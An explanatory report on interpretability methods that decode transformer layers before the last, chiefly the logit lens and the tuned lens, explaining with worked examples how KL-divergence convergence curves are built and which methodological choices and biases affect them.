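# Measuring how a neural network's intermediate layers converge toward its final output

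## How a network's layers lead to its output

A deep neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and a final step converts the last layer's output into an answer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied that step, or a modified version of it, to earlier layers. They can then measure how far each layer's provisional answer is from the network's final answer. The gap usually shrinks with depth and is often small well before the last layer. Researchers have used these measurements to make claims about where in a model an answer forms, whether the late layers do useful work, and how much computation stopping early could save. How well the measurements support these claims depends on details of the method that are easy to overlook.

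### From a sentence to a distribution over words

Given the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the", a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, made up mostly of words and fragments of words. The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used as the test case in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each of the five words in the example is one token, an embedding matrix turns them into five vectors of 1,600 numbers each. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, each of which returns vectors of the same length.

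Inside a layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, there are two parts. Attention gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, so that the vector at the final "the" can come to depend on "kettle". A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. With h(l) for the vector at one position after l layers, and F for everything the next layer computes, the update is

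h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

Although the notation doesn't show it, F is a different function in each layer and also depends, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every state is therefore a vector of the same length, so the operation that turns the last state into an output can also be applied to earlier ones. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and the output step mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for a lot of information that the output step doesn't use.

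After the last layer, the network normalizes the resulting vector. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods remove the effect of the vector's overall length. Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside in their analysis because, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map up to a rescaling. This simplification is less justified when decoding an early layer, because the divisor is then computed from that layer's state and may differ from the final divisor.

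The unembedding matrix, W, then produces one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole output step in one line, here in slightly simpler notation, with L for the number of layers and LN for the normalization:

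final prediction = softmax(W · LN(h(L))).

A network with a three-item vocabulary might give "stove", "table" and "floor" logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the final prediction, a distribution with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Some current models depart from the simple update by carrying several residual streams in parallel and mixing them with learned weights at every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both describe language models of this kind, and Motif 3 uses four streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Decoding an intermediate layer of such a model first requires a rule for merging the streams.

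### Decoding a layer before the last

A layer-wise prediction is the distribution over the vocabulary obtained by decoding the state after a given layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, describes it as what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The decoding rule is called a readout. The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the network's own final normalization and unembedding unchanged. Other readouts first correct the state.

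Suppose the readout after layer 20 gives "stove", "table" and "floor" logits of 0, 1 and 0. The layer-wise prediction is then 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, with "table" in the lead. To put a number on its distance from the final prediction, researchers most often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the final prediction and q for the layer-wise one,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

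where the sum runs over every item v in the vocabulary. The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. The KL divergence is the extra surprise, on average, for someone who relies on the layer's probabilities while the tokens actually follow the final ones. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit: a layer that gives almost no probability to the network's eventual favorite can score arbitrarily badly.

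The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, the divergence is 0.47 nats, or 0.68 bits. Papers use both units, and a threshold of 0.5 is stricter in bits than in nats. Swapping p and q also changes the result, to 0.43 nats.

Plotting the divergence against layer number gives a convergence curve, either for one position in one text or averaged over many positions. With the logit lens, the curve must end at zero because the readout and the network's own output step are the same computation at the last layer, so only the values at earlier layers are informative.

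The curve also doesn't measure whether the network is right. If the text actually continues with "table", layer 20's prediction was better and the later layers moved away from it, yet the curve still falls to zero. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that this happens when a prompt contains misleading examples, with accuracy on the correct answers peaking at intermediate layers and then declining.

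### Where the idea came from

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of image-classification networks. Each probe predicted an image's true class from that layer's features, and training the probes did not change the network. In ResNet-50, a residual network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last residual layer, with almost no increases along the way.

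Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the falling error shows that features become easier for a linear classifier to use. In a language model, however, attention can bring new information to a position from elsewhere in the text, so a falling convergence curve may reflect added information, a more readable arrangement of existing information, or both.

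Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the first layer in a group of successive layers roughly estimates a set of features and the rest improve that estimate. They tested this on a 50-layer image network with 5,000 validation images, treating the output of each stage (a run of layers with the same dimensions) as the target. The average error of the intermediate estimates was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed with depth within each stage. The last stage fit the proposal less well because its estimates were too low.

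*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gave the refinement view a mathematical form. If a layer's contribution F is small, adding it to the state changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by roughly the dot product of F and the gradient of the loss at that state. Training therefore favors contributions that point against the gradient, which makes each layer resemble a small step of gradient descent on the state. As expected, the measured cosine between contribution and gradient was negative throughout, and more negative in the later layers. The approximation is weakest in the early layers. In two of the four networks tested, the first few layers added vectors up to twice as long as the incoming state, so refinement describes the later layers of a network better than the early ones.

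The same paper attached the network's classifier directly after intermediate layers and found that accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. This is almost a layer-wise prediction as this report uses the term. It worked only within the last stage, because image networks of this type change the dimensions of the state between stages, so the classifier doesn't fit the earlier ones. GPT-type language models keep the same dimensions from layer to layer.

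In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's intermediate layers into next-token distributions. These approached the final distribution gradually, often coming close long before the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called this sequence of distributions the prediction trajectory and reported that it had a strong tendency to converge smoothly.

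### Three questions that sound similar

A probe like those Alain and Bengio trained can test for any labeled fact, such as whether a sentence is about a kitchen. It may succeed at a layer whose prediction is still far from the final one, or on facts that never affect the output. The probe's target comes from human labels, whereas a convergence curve uses the network's own output as the target. One reason Belrose and colleagues give for training readouts on the network's output is that training on true labels rewards a readout for learning things the network has not. Even so, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that information decoded from a state may play no part in the prediction.

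Other studies compare the vectors of two layers directly, but their similarity is a poor guide to the predictions they produce. Two vectors can point in almost the same direction yet differ in the component that separates "stove" from "table", or differ greatly in dimensions that barely affect the predictions. Similarity is also a poor guide to how much each vector contributes to the output. Peng and colleagues studied a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel streams, zeroed two of the streams, and then restored one. For one pair with fairly similar contents, restoring one stream undid 82 percent of the damage to the output on average, while restoring the other undid 67 percent. They compared parallel streams at the same layer, but successive layers with similar contents should also be able to differ in how much they contribute.

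Another way to test a layer's contribution is to delete it, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the error rises. Greff and colleagues summarize experiments in which removing any layer of VGG, an image network without residual connections, raised its error to around 90 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. Residual networks lost little from the removal of most single layers, although Jastrzębski and colleagues found that two of theirs collapsed when they dropped the first layers. Removal can give a different result from decoding because it alters all later computation, while decoding leaves the computation unchanged. For example, a layer might leave the prediction at one position unchanged but still supply information that attention carries to a later position. The convergence curve would then look flat at that layer, even though removing it would do harm. *Beyond the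 Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats decoding as evidence about what a state represents and adds separate interventions to test whether the model uses that information.

### Four choices behind every curve

Whether a network "converges by layer 30" can depend on the choice of readout, the measure of the gap from the final output, the method for summarizing that gap across layers, and the sample of inputs.

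How early a model's eventual prediction can be detected depends on the readout. Lombardo and colleagues compared the logit lens with a trained readout on two 32-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. The trained readout ranked the eventual token first at about 20 percent of positions from layer 1 onward, while the logit lens rarely did so until the final phase. However, Elhage and colleagues point out that even a model with no layers can learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so the trained readout's success at layer 1 may come largely from such pairs.

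The choice of measure affects whether a layer counts as converged, even in the three-word example. Suppose a later layer gives "stove", "table" and "floor" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A researcher who tracks top guesses would count the layer as converged, because its top guess matches the final one. But the KL divergence is still 0.18 nats, because the layer spreads its probability far more evenly than the final output does.

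Different ways of summarizing convergence across inputs can give very different depths. Suppose 100 inputs to a 48-layer model each start at a divergence of 4 nats and drop to zero in a single step, 60 of them at layer 10 and 40 at layer 40. The median convergence depth is layer 10 and the mean is layer 22, but the averaged curve does not fall below 1 nat until layer 40. Between the two drops, the averaged curve stays at 1.6 nats, a value that no individual input has at any layer.

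In the original GPT-2 post, the layer at which the prediction took shape varied with the sample text. On most tokens from the abstract of a research paper, the network's uncertainty had fallen sharply by the middle layers. On a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct next word, "plasma", appeared only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the text.

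## The logit lens: decoding a layer with the network's own output step

The GPT-2 results came from the logit lens, which has no trained parts and no settings to choose. Its formula follows from the residual update, which makes the last state equal to any earlier state plus everything that the later layers add:

h(L) = h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)).

The output step turns this sum into the final logits:

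final logits = W · LN(h(l) + later updates).

Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting the later updates to zero. After the softmax, that leaves

layer-wise prediction = softmax(W · LN(h(l))).

In the kettle example, the readout after layer 20 gave logits of 0, 1 and 0 for "stove", "table" and "floor", and the final logits were 2, 1 and 0. If the normalization is the same in both cases, the later layers added 2 to the "stove" logit and 0 to the other two. The lens leaves out this contribution.

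Training only improves the output of the complete network, so the output is not guaranteed to be sensible when the layers after the decoded one add nothing.

### Where normalization enters

Barez and colleagues simplify the lens to W · h(l), without normalization. Dividing a state by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order but changes their size, which affects how sharply the softmax concentrates the probability. If the vectors in the stream grow longer with depth, the simplified lens gives early layers flatter probability distributions than later ones, even where the states point in the same direction. The normalization's learned scale and shift can also change the order of the logits, because they give some entries of the state more weight than others.

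This step is easy to get wrong. Some software libraries return the last state after normalization and all the others before it, so a program that normalizes every state normalizes the last one twice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a particular word, describes a simple safeguard of applying the final normalization only once and checking for every prompt that the lens at the last layer reproduces the network's actual output.

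The derivation also assumes that each layer normalizes its input and then adds its result to an untouched stream, an arrangement known as pre-LN. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalizes after each addition (post-LN):

h(l+1) = LN(h(l) + F(h(l))).

The last state is then no longer a plain sum. Setting the later updates to zero still leaves a chain of normalizations between layer l and the output, each with its own learned scale and shift. A lens derived in the same way has to pass the state through the whole chain before the unembedding. A later section describes a modified lens built for a chess network. Belrose and colleagues designed their methods mainly for pre-LN models, which are far more common among leading language models. They left the post-LN model OPT-350M out of their comparisons.

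### What GPT-2's layers decode to

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on two stretches of ten tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and plotted the results in three ways.

One plot showed the top guess at each layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and eventually a comma, but the text continued with "billion". Early guesses were often wrong but had the right part of speech or style. Some of the earliest layers gave nonsense, such as "Garland".

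Another plot showed where the network's final top guess ranked at each layer. A token can rank second or third for many layers before it becomes the top guess, and a plot of only the top guesses doesn't show this.

A third plot showed the KL divergence from the final prediction, including that of the input embedding before any layer had acted on it. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so decoding the embedding gives nearly all the probability to the current token. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so this prediction is usually wrong, and the embedding's divergences went far above 30. After one layer, the decoded distribution was already more like the final output than like the input, and the divergence then fell smoothly.

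Part of that first drop comes from the measure. A layer that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats (15.6 bits), so a value above 30 is much worse than having no information about the next token. The first layer could produce most of the drop just by removing the confident wrong guess, without moving toward the right one.

The KL divergence is also not a distance, so a layer can be close to the output without being far from the input. After readers of the post raised this, nostalgebraist added plots of the divergence from the input distribution. In these plots, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, well above the bottom of the vocabulary.

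The added plots also help interpret the "plasma" passage, where the lens showed the repeated word only in the very last layers. At the word's first occurrence, the input token stayed unusually prominent through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not preserved this way. If the guess is right, the lens may be accurate in showing the second "plasma" so late, because attention copied the word from the earlier position only near the end. But the lens would give the same result if attention had copied the word much earlier and stored it in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

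### Why it can work, and a network on which it would not

The post gives two reasons why the output step might decode earlier states meaningfully. In a residual network, a layer that adds nothing leaves the stream unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer unless training favors changing them. Developers also usually train transformers with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This favors many small changes over one large one, since a single change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

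Belrose and colleagues found direct evidence of gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, by repeating the gradient test that Jastrzębski and colleagues had run on image networks. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95 percent of the time. The cosines between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size, but that is still large for vectors with 8.4 million entries. Virtually all the measured cosines fell below −0.0006, compared with only 5 percent of those between random vectors with the same number of entries.

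There is also a reason to expect the logit lens to work best near the output. The lens treats every layer as if a small change in that layer's state reached the final state unaltered, which is to say, as if the effect were the identity map. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the effect comes closer to the identity map in later layers.

These reasons don't fully explain the GPT-2 plots. nostalgebraist expected early layers to decode to the input and later ones to shift gradually toward the output, and was puzzled that the input disappeared from the decoded tokens after one layer.

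They also don't guarantee that the lens will work. The post describes a hypothetical network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its state at each layer before doing anything else. In a small version without normalization, the state has two entries, (2, 0), and the unembedding reads the logit for "stove" from the first entry and the logit for "table" from the second. The lens gives "stove" a probability of 0.88. If the layer also turns the state by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), and the next layer turns it back before doing its usual work, the network's output is unchanged for every input and the state contains the same information. But the lens now gives "table" a probability of 0.88, and this reading diverges from the earlier one by 1.52 nats.

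To make this turn, a residual layer would have to add (−2, 2), a vector 1.4 times as long as the state. A single layer is unlikely to rotate the state that far, but smaller rotations could accumulate over dozens of layers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the residual stream has no built-in basis, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

A correct answer from the lens is therefore strong evidence that the state encodes the answer, but a wrong one is only weak evidence that the information is missing. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, argues that a correct answer from the lens is more informative than a successful probe because it shows that the state encodes the answer along a direction the output step uses.

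### Models on which the lens fails

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. A variant that keeps the network's last layer made some models much easier to interpret:

layer-wise prediction = softmax(W · LN(h(l) + F_last(h(l)))).

This version skips only the layers between l and the last one. Keeping the last layer helps if it prepares the state for the output step, for instance by canceling a large component that earlier layers keep in the stream. But the last layer also does some of the network's computation, so a low divergence no longer shows that the state at l was ready for output without it. The curve also reaches zero one layer sooner, because applying the last layer to the state just before it gives the full network's output.

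Belrose and colleagues judged the variant only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the abstract of the original transformer paper as input, the variant's top predictions were not interpretable before layer 21. They also found that the ordinary lens worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. On both models, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

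Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so any part of the embedding that remains in the stream raises the logit of the input token. This probably contributes to the problem but can't fully explain it, because GPT-2 also shares its matrix and its layers almost never decoded to the input. A convergence curve for BLOOM or OPT-125M would show a large gap from the final prediction in these layers, and much of that gap might reflect leftover input.

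Belrose and colleagues describe three ways in which an intermediate state can be unsuitable for the output step.

The later updates may have an average far from zero. Suppose that the later layers lower the logit of "table" by 5 on every input. Earlier layers can then leave it 5 too high without affecting the final output, but the lens will show "table" as a top prediction on every input. In such a network, replacing the later updates with zero is arbitrary, and replacing them with their average would be better.

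A few dimensions of the stream may also vary far more than the rest, but only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, two such outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the states from there on. Ostrow and colleagues describe transformer states as heavy-tailed, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the others.

Normalization spreads the effect of these outliers to every logit. Take a state with 1,600 entries of size 1 and raise two of them to 100. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 3.7, so normalization shrinks the other entries by that factor. If the three kettle logits depend only on those other entries, they fall from 2, 1 and 0 to about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the probability of "stove" drops from 0.67 to 0.43, and the divergence rises from zero to 0.13 nats. Two outliers can thus make a layer appear not to have converged,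 even when they affect these logits only through normalization.

Even without the outliers, the covariance of the states changes with depth. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each entry of its state varies across inputs and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices were less alike the farther apart the layers were, a pattern that Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which the unembedding is trained to read. The tuned lens, covered in the next section, adds a trained correction to each state to deal with these problems.

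### Bias in the average prediction

A lens can be wrong at individual positions and still be right on average. Suppose the final prediction gives "stove" a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at another, an average of 0.5. A lens that gives 0.6 and 0.4 is less certain at both positions but has the same average. A lens that gives 0.9 and 0.5 matches the first position exactly, but its average is 0.7, so it gives "stove" too much probability on average.

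Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens for bias. They averaged each layer's predictions over all positions in a dataset and measured the KL divergence between that average and the average of the final predictions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept. The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits, even though the larger model has 75 times as many parameters.

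This comparison is demanding because both Pythia models learned to match the token frequencies of the same training data, which even a weak model can do, while intermediate layers aren't trained to match them through the logit lens. Still, 4 bits is a large bias. The divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the divergences at individual positions, so a convergence curve averaged over the same data would be at least as high as the bias at every layer. For most of GPT-Neo-2.7B's depth, the curve could not fall below about 4 bits, however close the network was to its final prediction.

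Belrose and colleagues also use the bias to argue against reading the sequence of predictions as beliefs that the network updates as it gathers evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to become more confident that it will rain should already be more confident now. The logit lens's predictions do move predictably. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 on average, an observer who knows this can bet on "the" at the lens's odds and make money in the long run.

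The argument rules out interpreting the lens's output literally as rational belief. The bias may come from replacing the later updates with zero, so the argument doesn't show that the network's own computation is irrational. The absence of bias wouldn't establish the belief interpretation either. A readout that ignored the text and always gave each token its average probability would be unbiased but contain no information about any particular input.

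Bias undermines statements about how far a layer is from the final output, because part of that distance is the same for every input. It matters less when comparing two kinds of text at the same layer, because the shared offset largely cancels.

### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that early layers are hard to read with the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped the lens's top guesses by token frequency. In early layers, most guesses fell outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Those less frequent tokens number in the tens of thousands and make up by far the largest share of the vocabulary, so picking tokens more or less at random would produce the same pattern. The study therefore attributes the pattern to the lens and not to the models. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the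 lens only on the last ten layers for a similar reason.

The starting point of the curve also depends on whether the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a design that has become less common since GPT-2. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all use separate matrices. In models with separate matrices, they found that the average cosine similarity between a token's embedding and unembedding vectors was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. There is therefore no reason to expect that decoding such a model's embeddings will return the input token or anything else meaningful. In the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion parameters share one matrix and those from 8 billion upward do not, so comparing early layers across sizes also compares the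 two designs.

However, sharing the matrix doesn't bring early layers closer to the output. Lopardo and colleagues used a trained readout on two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one without, which also differed in their training data. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits without it.

The layer where the lens starts to work varies widely between models with similar purposes. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied it to two models that take speech as input. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the lens's accuracy reached 40 percent in the middle layers and rose steadily toward 100 percent from layer 21. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 and then climbed steeply. Kimi-Audio may make its predictions later, or it may represent them in a way the unembedding can't decode before layer 19.

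*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) comes closer to a real case of the rotated network. In three models that process text, images and sound, the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, while trained linear probes detected misleading inputs with 83 to 99 percent accuracy. The states clearly contained information about whether an input was misleading, in directions that the output step doesn't use. But the models may not use that information in their answers, in which case the lens would be accurate in showing no prediction of the correct answer.

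Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on twelve short tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. The logit lens could decode correct answers only in late layers, around layers 28 to 32. Yet a vector derived from worked examples could make a model perform the task when added to an early layer, usually between layers 2 and 8. This sometimes worked even when the lens could not decode the answer at any layer.

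To test whether mismatched coordinates caused the gaps, Nadaf rescaled and shifted each entry of the states to match the final layer. The correction closed only one of 14 gaps, although the size of the correction needed differed about tenfold between families. This doesn't rule out a mismatch, because a correction that treats each entry separately can't undo a rotation. Nadaf also ran the lens on prompts without worked examples, while the added vector carried information from such examples, so in some cases the states may not have contained the answer.

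The lens works much better when the network's design keeps the states in the same format. *Beyond the Training Horizon* applied it to small transformers that pass their state through the same three layers repeatedly. In one design, the lens recovered the correct intermediate result after every pass with 100 percent accuracy at the position where the network gives its answer, even on inputs longer than those in training. Its accuracy was low at the other positions tested. The number of passes during training varied with the length of the input, so the output step had to read the answer position after different numbers of passes.

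The choice of readout may also matter less when the question is narrow. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an analysis of 100 yes-or-no questions and found no significant effect on its results. The test used a single training run and only some of the layers. It also compared a positive answer with a negative one, so any bias that raises or lowers both equally cancels out. Such a bias can still distort a convergence curve over the whole vocabulary.

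## Trained and fitted readouts: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens leaves out what the later layers add. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens instead include an estimate of that contribution, made from data with one matrix per layer. But they estimate different things and can give very different curves for the same network.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps, each aimed at a fault of the logit lens. They first replaced the zero that stands in for the later updates with a constant vector b(l), which training chooses separately for each layer. If the later layers lower the logit of "table" by 5 on every input, b(l) can do the same. They then added a matrix A(l), which can turn, stretch and mix the entries of the state to match the coordinates that the unembedding reads:

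layer-wise prediction = softmax(W · LN(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))).

Each layer's map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, which makes it an affine map. Belrose and colleagues call this map a translator. In the rotated two-entry network from the discussion of the logit lens, the state (0, 2) decoded to "table", although the network's final output would be "stove". A matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns this state back into (2, 0), which the lens decodes to "stove".

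Training adjusts only A(l) and b(l), not the network itself. It minimizes the KL divergence from the final prediction to the layer-wise one, averaged over many positions, the same quantity that a convergence curve plots. For the largest GPT-2, each translator has about 2.6 million learned parameters, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches than training a translator, and often produced worse predictions.

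Every translator starts as the identity map, so the untrained lens is the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, at 2^18 (262,144) tokens per step, or about 65.5 million tokens total. The learning rate starts at 1, or at 0.25 if the lens keeps the network's last layer, and falls linearly. Where possible, the text comes from the validation set of the model's pretraining data, with a separate portion for evaluation. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

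Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise at the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also removed most of the bias in the average prediction.

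A translator also works on layers near the one it was trained for, with only a small rise in loss. Belrose and colleagues found this by applying each translator in Pythia 12B to every other layer. The loss rose more for pairs of layers whose states had less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This fits the idea that a network's coordinates drift gradually. The exception came from two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4. Translators trained on layers with these outliers did worse on layers without them than the reverse.

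Translators also transfer fairly well to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues combined the translators trained on LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna directly. They found no significant difference on chat conversations. On general web text, the transferred lens's divergence was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 1.2 bits per token, which is small compared with the logit lens's errors but large enough to change where a curve crosses a threshold such as 0.5 bits.

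### Work that the translator may do itself

A tuned lens often shows a low divergence at a layer where the logit lens shows a high one. It is tempting to conclude that the network had nearly settled on its prediction by then. There is a serious objection to that inference:

1. A convergence curve should show how far the network has come by a given layer.
2. Training rewards the translator for using anything in the state that helps to predict the final output, including information on which the network has not yet acted.
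3. The translator can therefore do part of the later layers' work itself, or guess the result.
4. A low divergence then describes the state and the translator together, and is weak evidence of what the network had done by that layer.

In the extreme case, the readout after each layer is an exact copy of all the remaining layers, with access to every position. Its divergence from the final output is then zero at every layer, so the curve is flat and contains no information about the network.

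The usual reply is that the tuned lens is only affine, so it can't do most of what a network's layers do. Suppose that two entries of the state are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and that the network ends up predicting "stove" when their signs match and "table" when they differ. No affine map can separate these cases, so the best translator gives both words a probability of 0.5. Once some layer multiplies the two entries and stores the product, a translator can extract the answer, and the curve drops because of the network's own computation.

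But suppose instead that the answer depends on the first entry alone, and the network doesn't copy that entry into a direction the unembedding uses until layer 40. A translator can make the same copy at layer 1. This can happen in ordinary text, since learning that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes no more than such a copy. A low divergence under a tuned lens therefore doesn't mean that the network has already done the work. A high divergence, if the lens is well trained, means that the remaining work needs more than an affine map or needs information from other positions.

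Training the translator on the network's output instead of the true next word gives some further protection, because it limits the translator to what the network will eventually predict. The translator can still produce that prediction at a layer where the network has not yet reached it.

### The best readout of an empty state

A trained readout can also lower the divergence without using the state. Imagine a layer whose state carries no information about the input. The readout must then give the same distribution q every time, while the final prediction p varies from input to input. Averaged over inputs, the divergence splits into two parts, with p̄ for the average of the final predictions:

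average of KL(p ‖ q) = average of KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

The first part doesn't depend on q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q equals p̄. The best readout of an empty state is therefore the average final prediction, a distribution dominated by common tokens.

Training can reduce a readout's average divergence from the final prediction without using any information from the layer. For example, the final prediction might give "stove" and "table" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one input, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another that is equally frequent. A readout that always gives 0.9 and 0.1 matches the first prediction exactly, but its average divergence over the two inputs is 0.88 nats. Training would lower this to 0.37 nats by making the readout always give 0.5 and 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

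The second part of the sum is the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. The logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was so large that much of the tuned lens's advantage on that model could come from correcting the average. An affine translator can make this correction by making b(l) very large compared with A(l) · h(l), but it can only approximate p̄ because b(l) has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens.

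The same reasoning applies to a state with partial information. If the readout can take any form, the best choice for each state is the average of the final predictions over all inputs that produce that state. The remaining divergence measures how much those predictions differ from one another. A trained readout is therefore closer to a forecast of the output than to a record of progress toward it. The divergence of p̄, easily computed from the same data, is the level a forecast could reach without access to the layer. Only the part of the curve below that level is evidence that the layer holds information about the particular input.

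### Testing whether the lens and the network use the same features

Belrose and colleagues tried to show that the tuned lens relies on features that the network also relies on. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction in the state that most influences the lens's output. To measure a direction's influence, it replaces the state's component along that direction with the average over a dataset and measures how much the lens's output changes in KL divergence. It then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found.

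They then erased each direction inside the network, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the network, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the network. The network was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the network's output by at least 0.002 bits.

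Another test measures whether an intervention changes the lens's prediction and the network's final prediction in the same way. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another randomly chosen input. They changed one position at a time, which keeps the altered state close to what the network normally produces. They then compared the resulting changes in log probability, giving more weight to tokens to which the network assigns high probability. If the swap makes "stove" less likely relative to "table" in both predictions, the two responses are aligned. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose toward the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

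These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens works mainly by exploiting correlations that the network ignores. But they don't rule out the possibility that the translator does computation that the network leaves to later layers. A direction that records the word "Barack" should matter to both the translator and the later layers, since both use it to predict "Obama". Erasing it would shift both outputs the same way, whether or not the network had begun to predict "Obama" at that layer.

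### Linear shortcuts, and why a derivative differs from a regression

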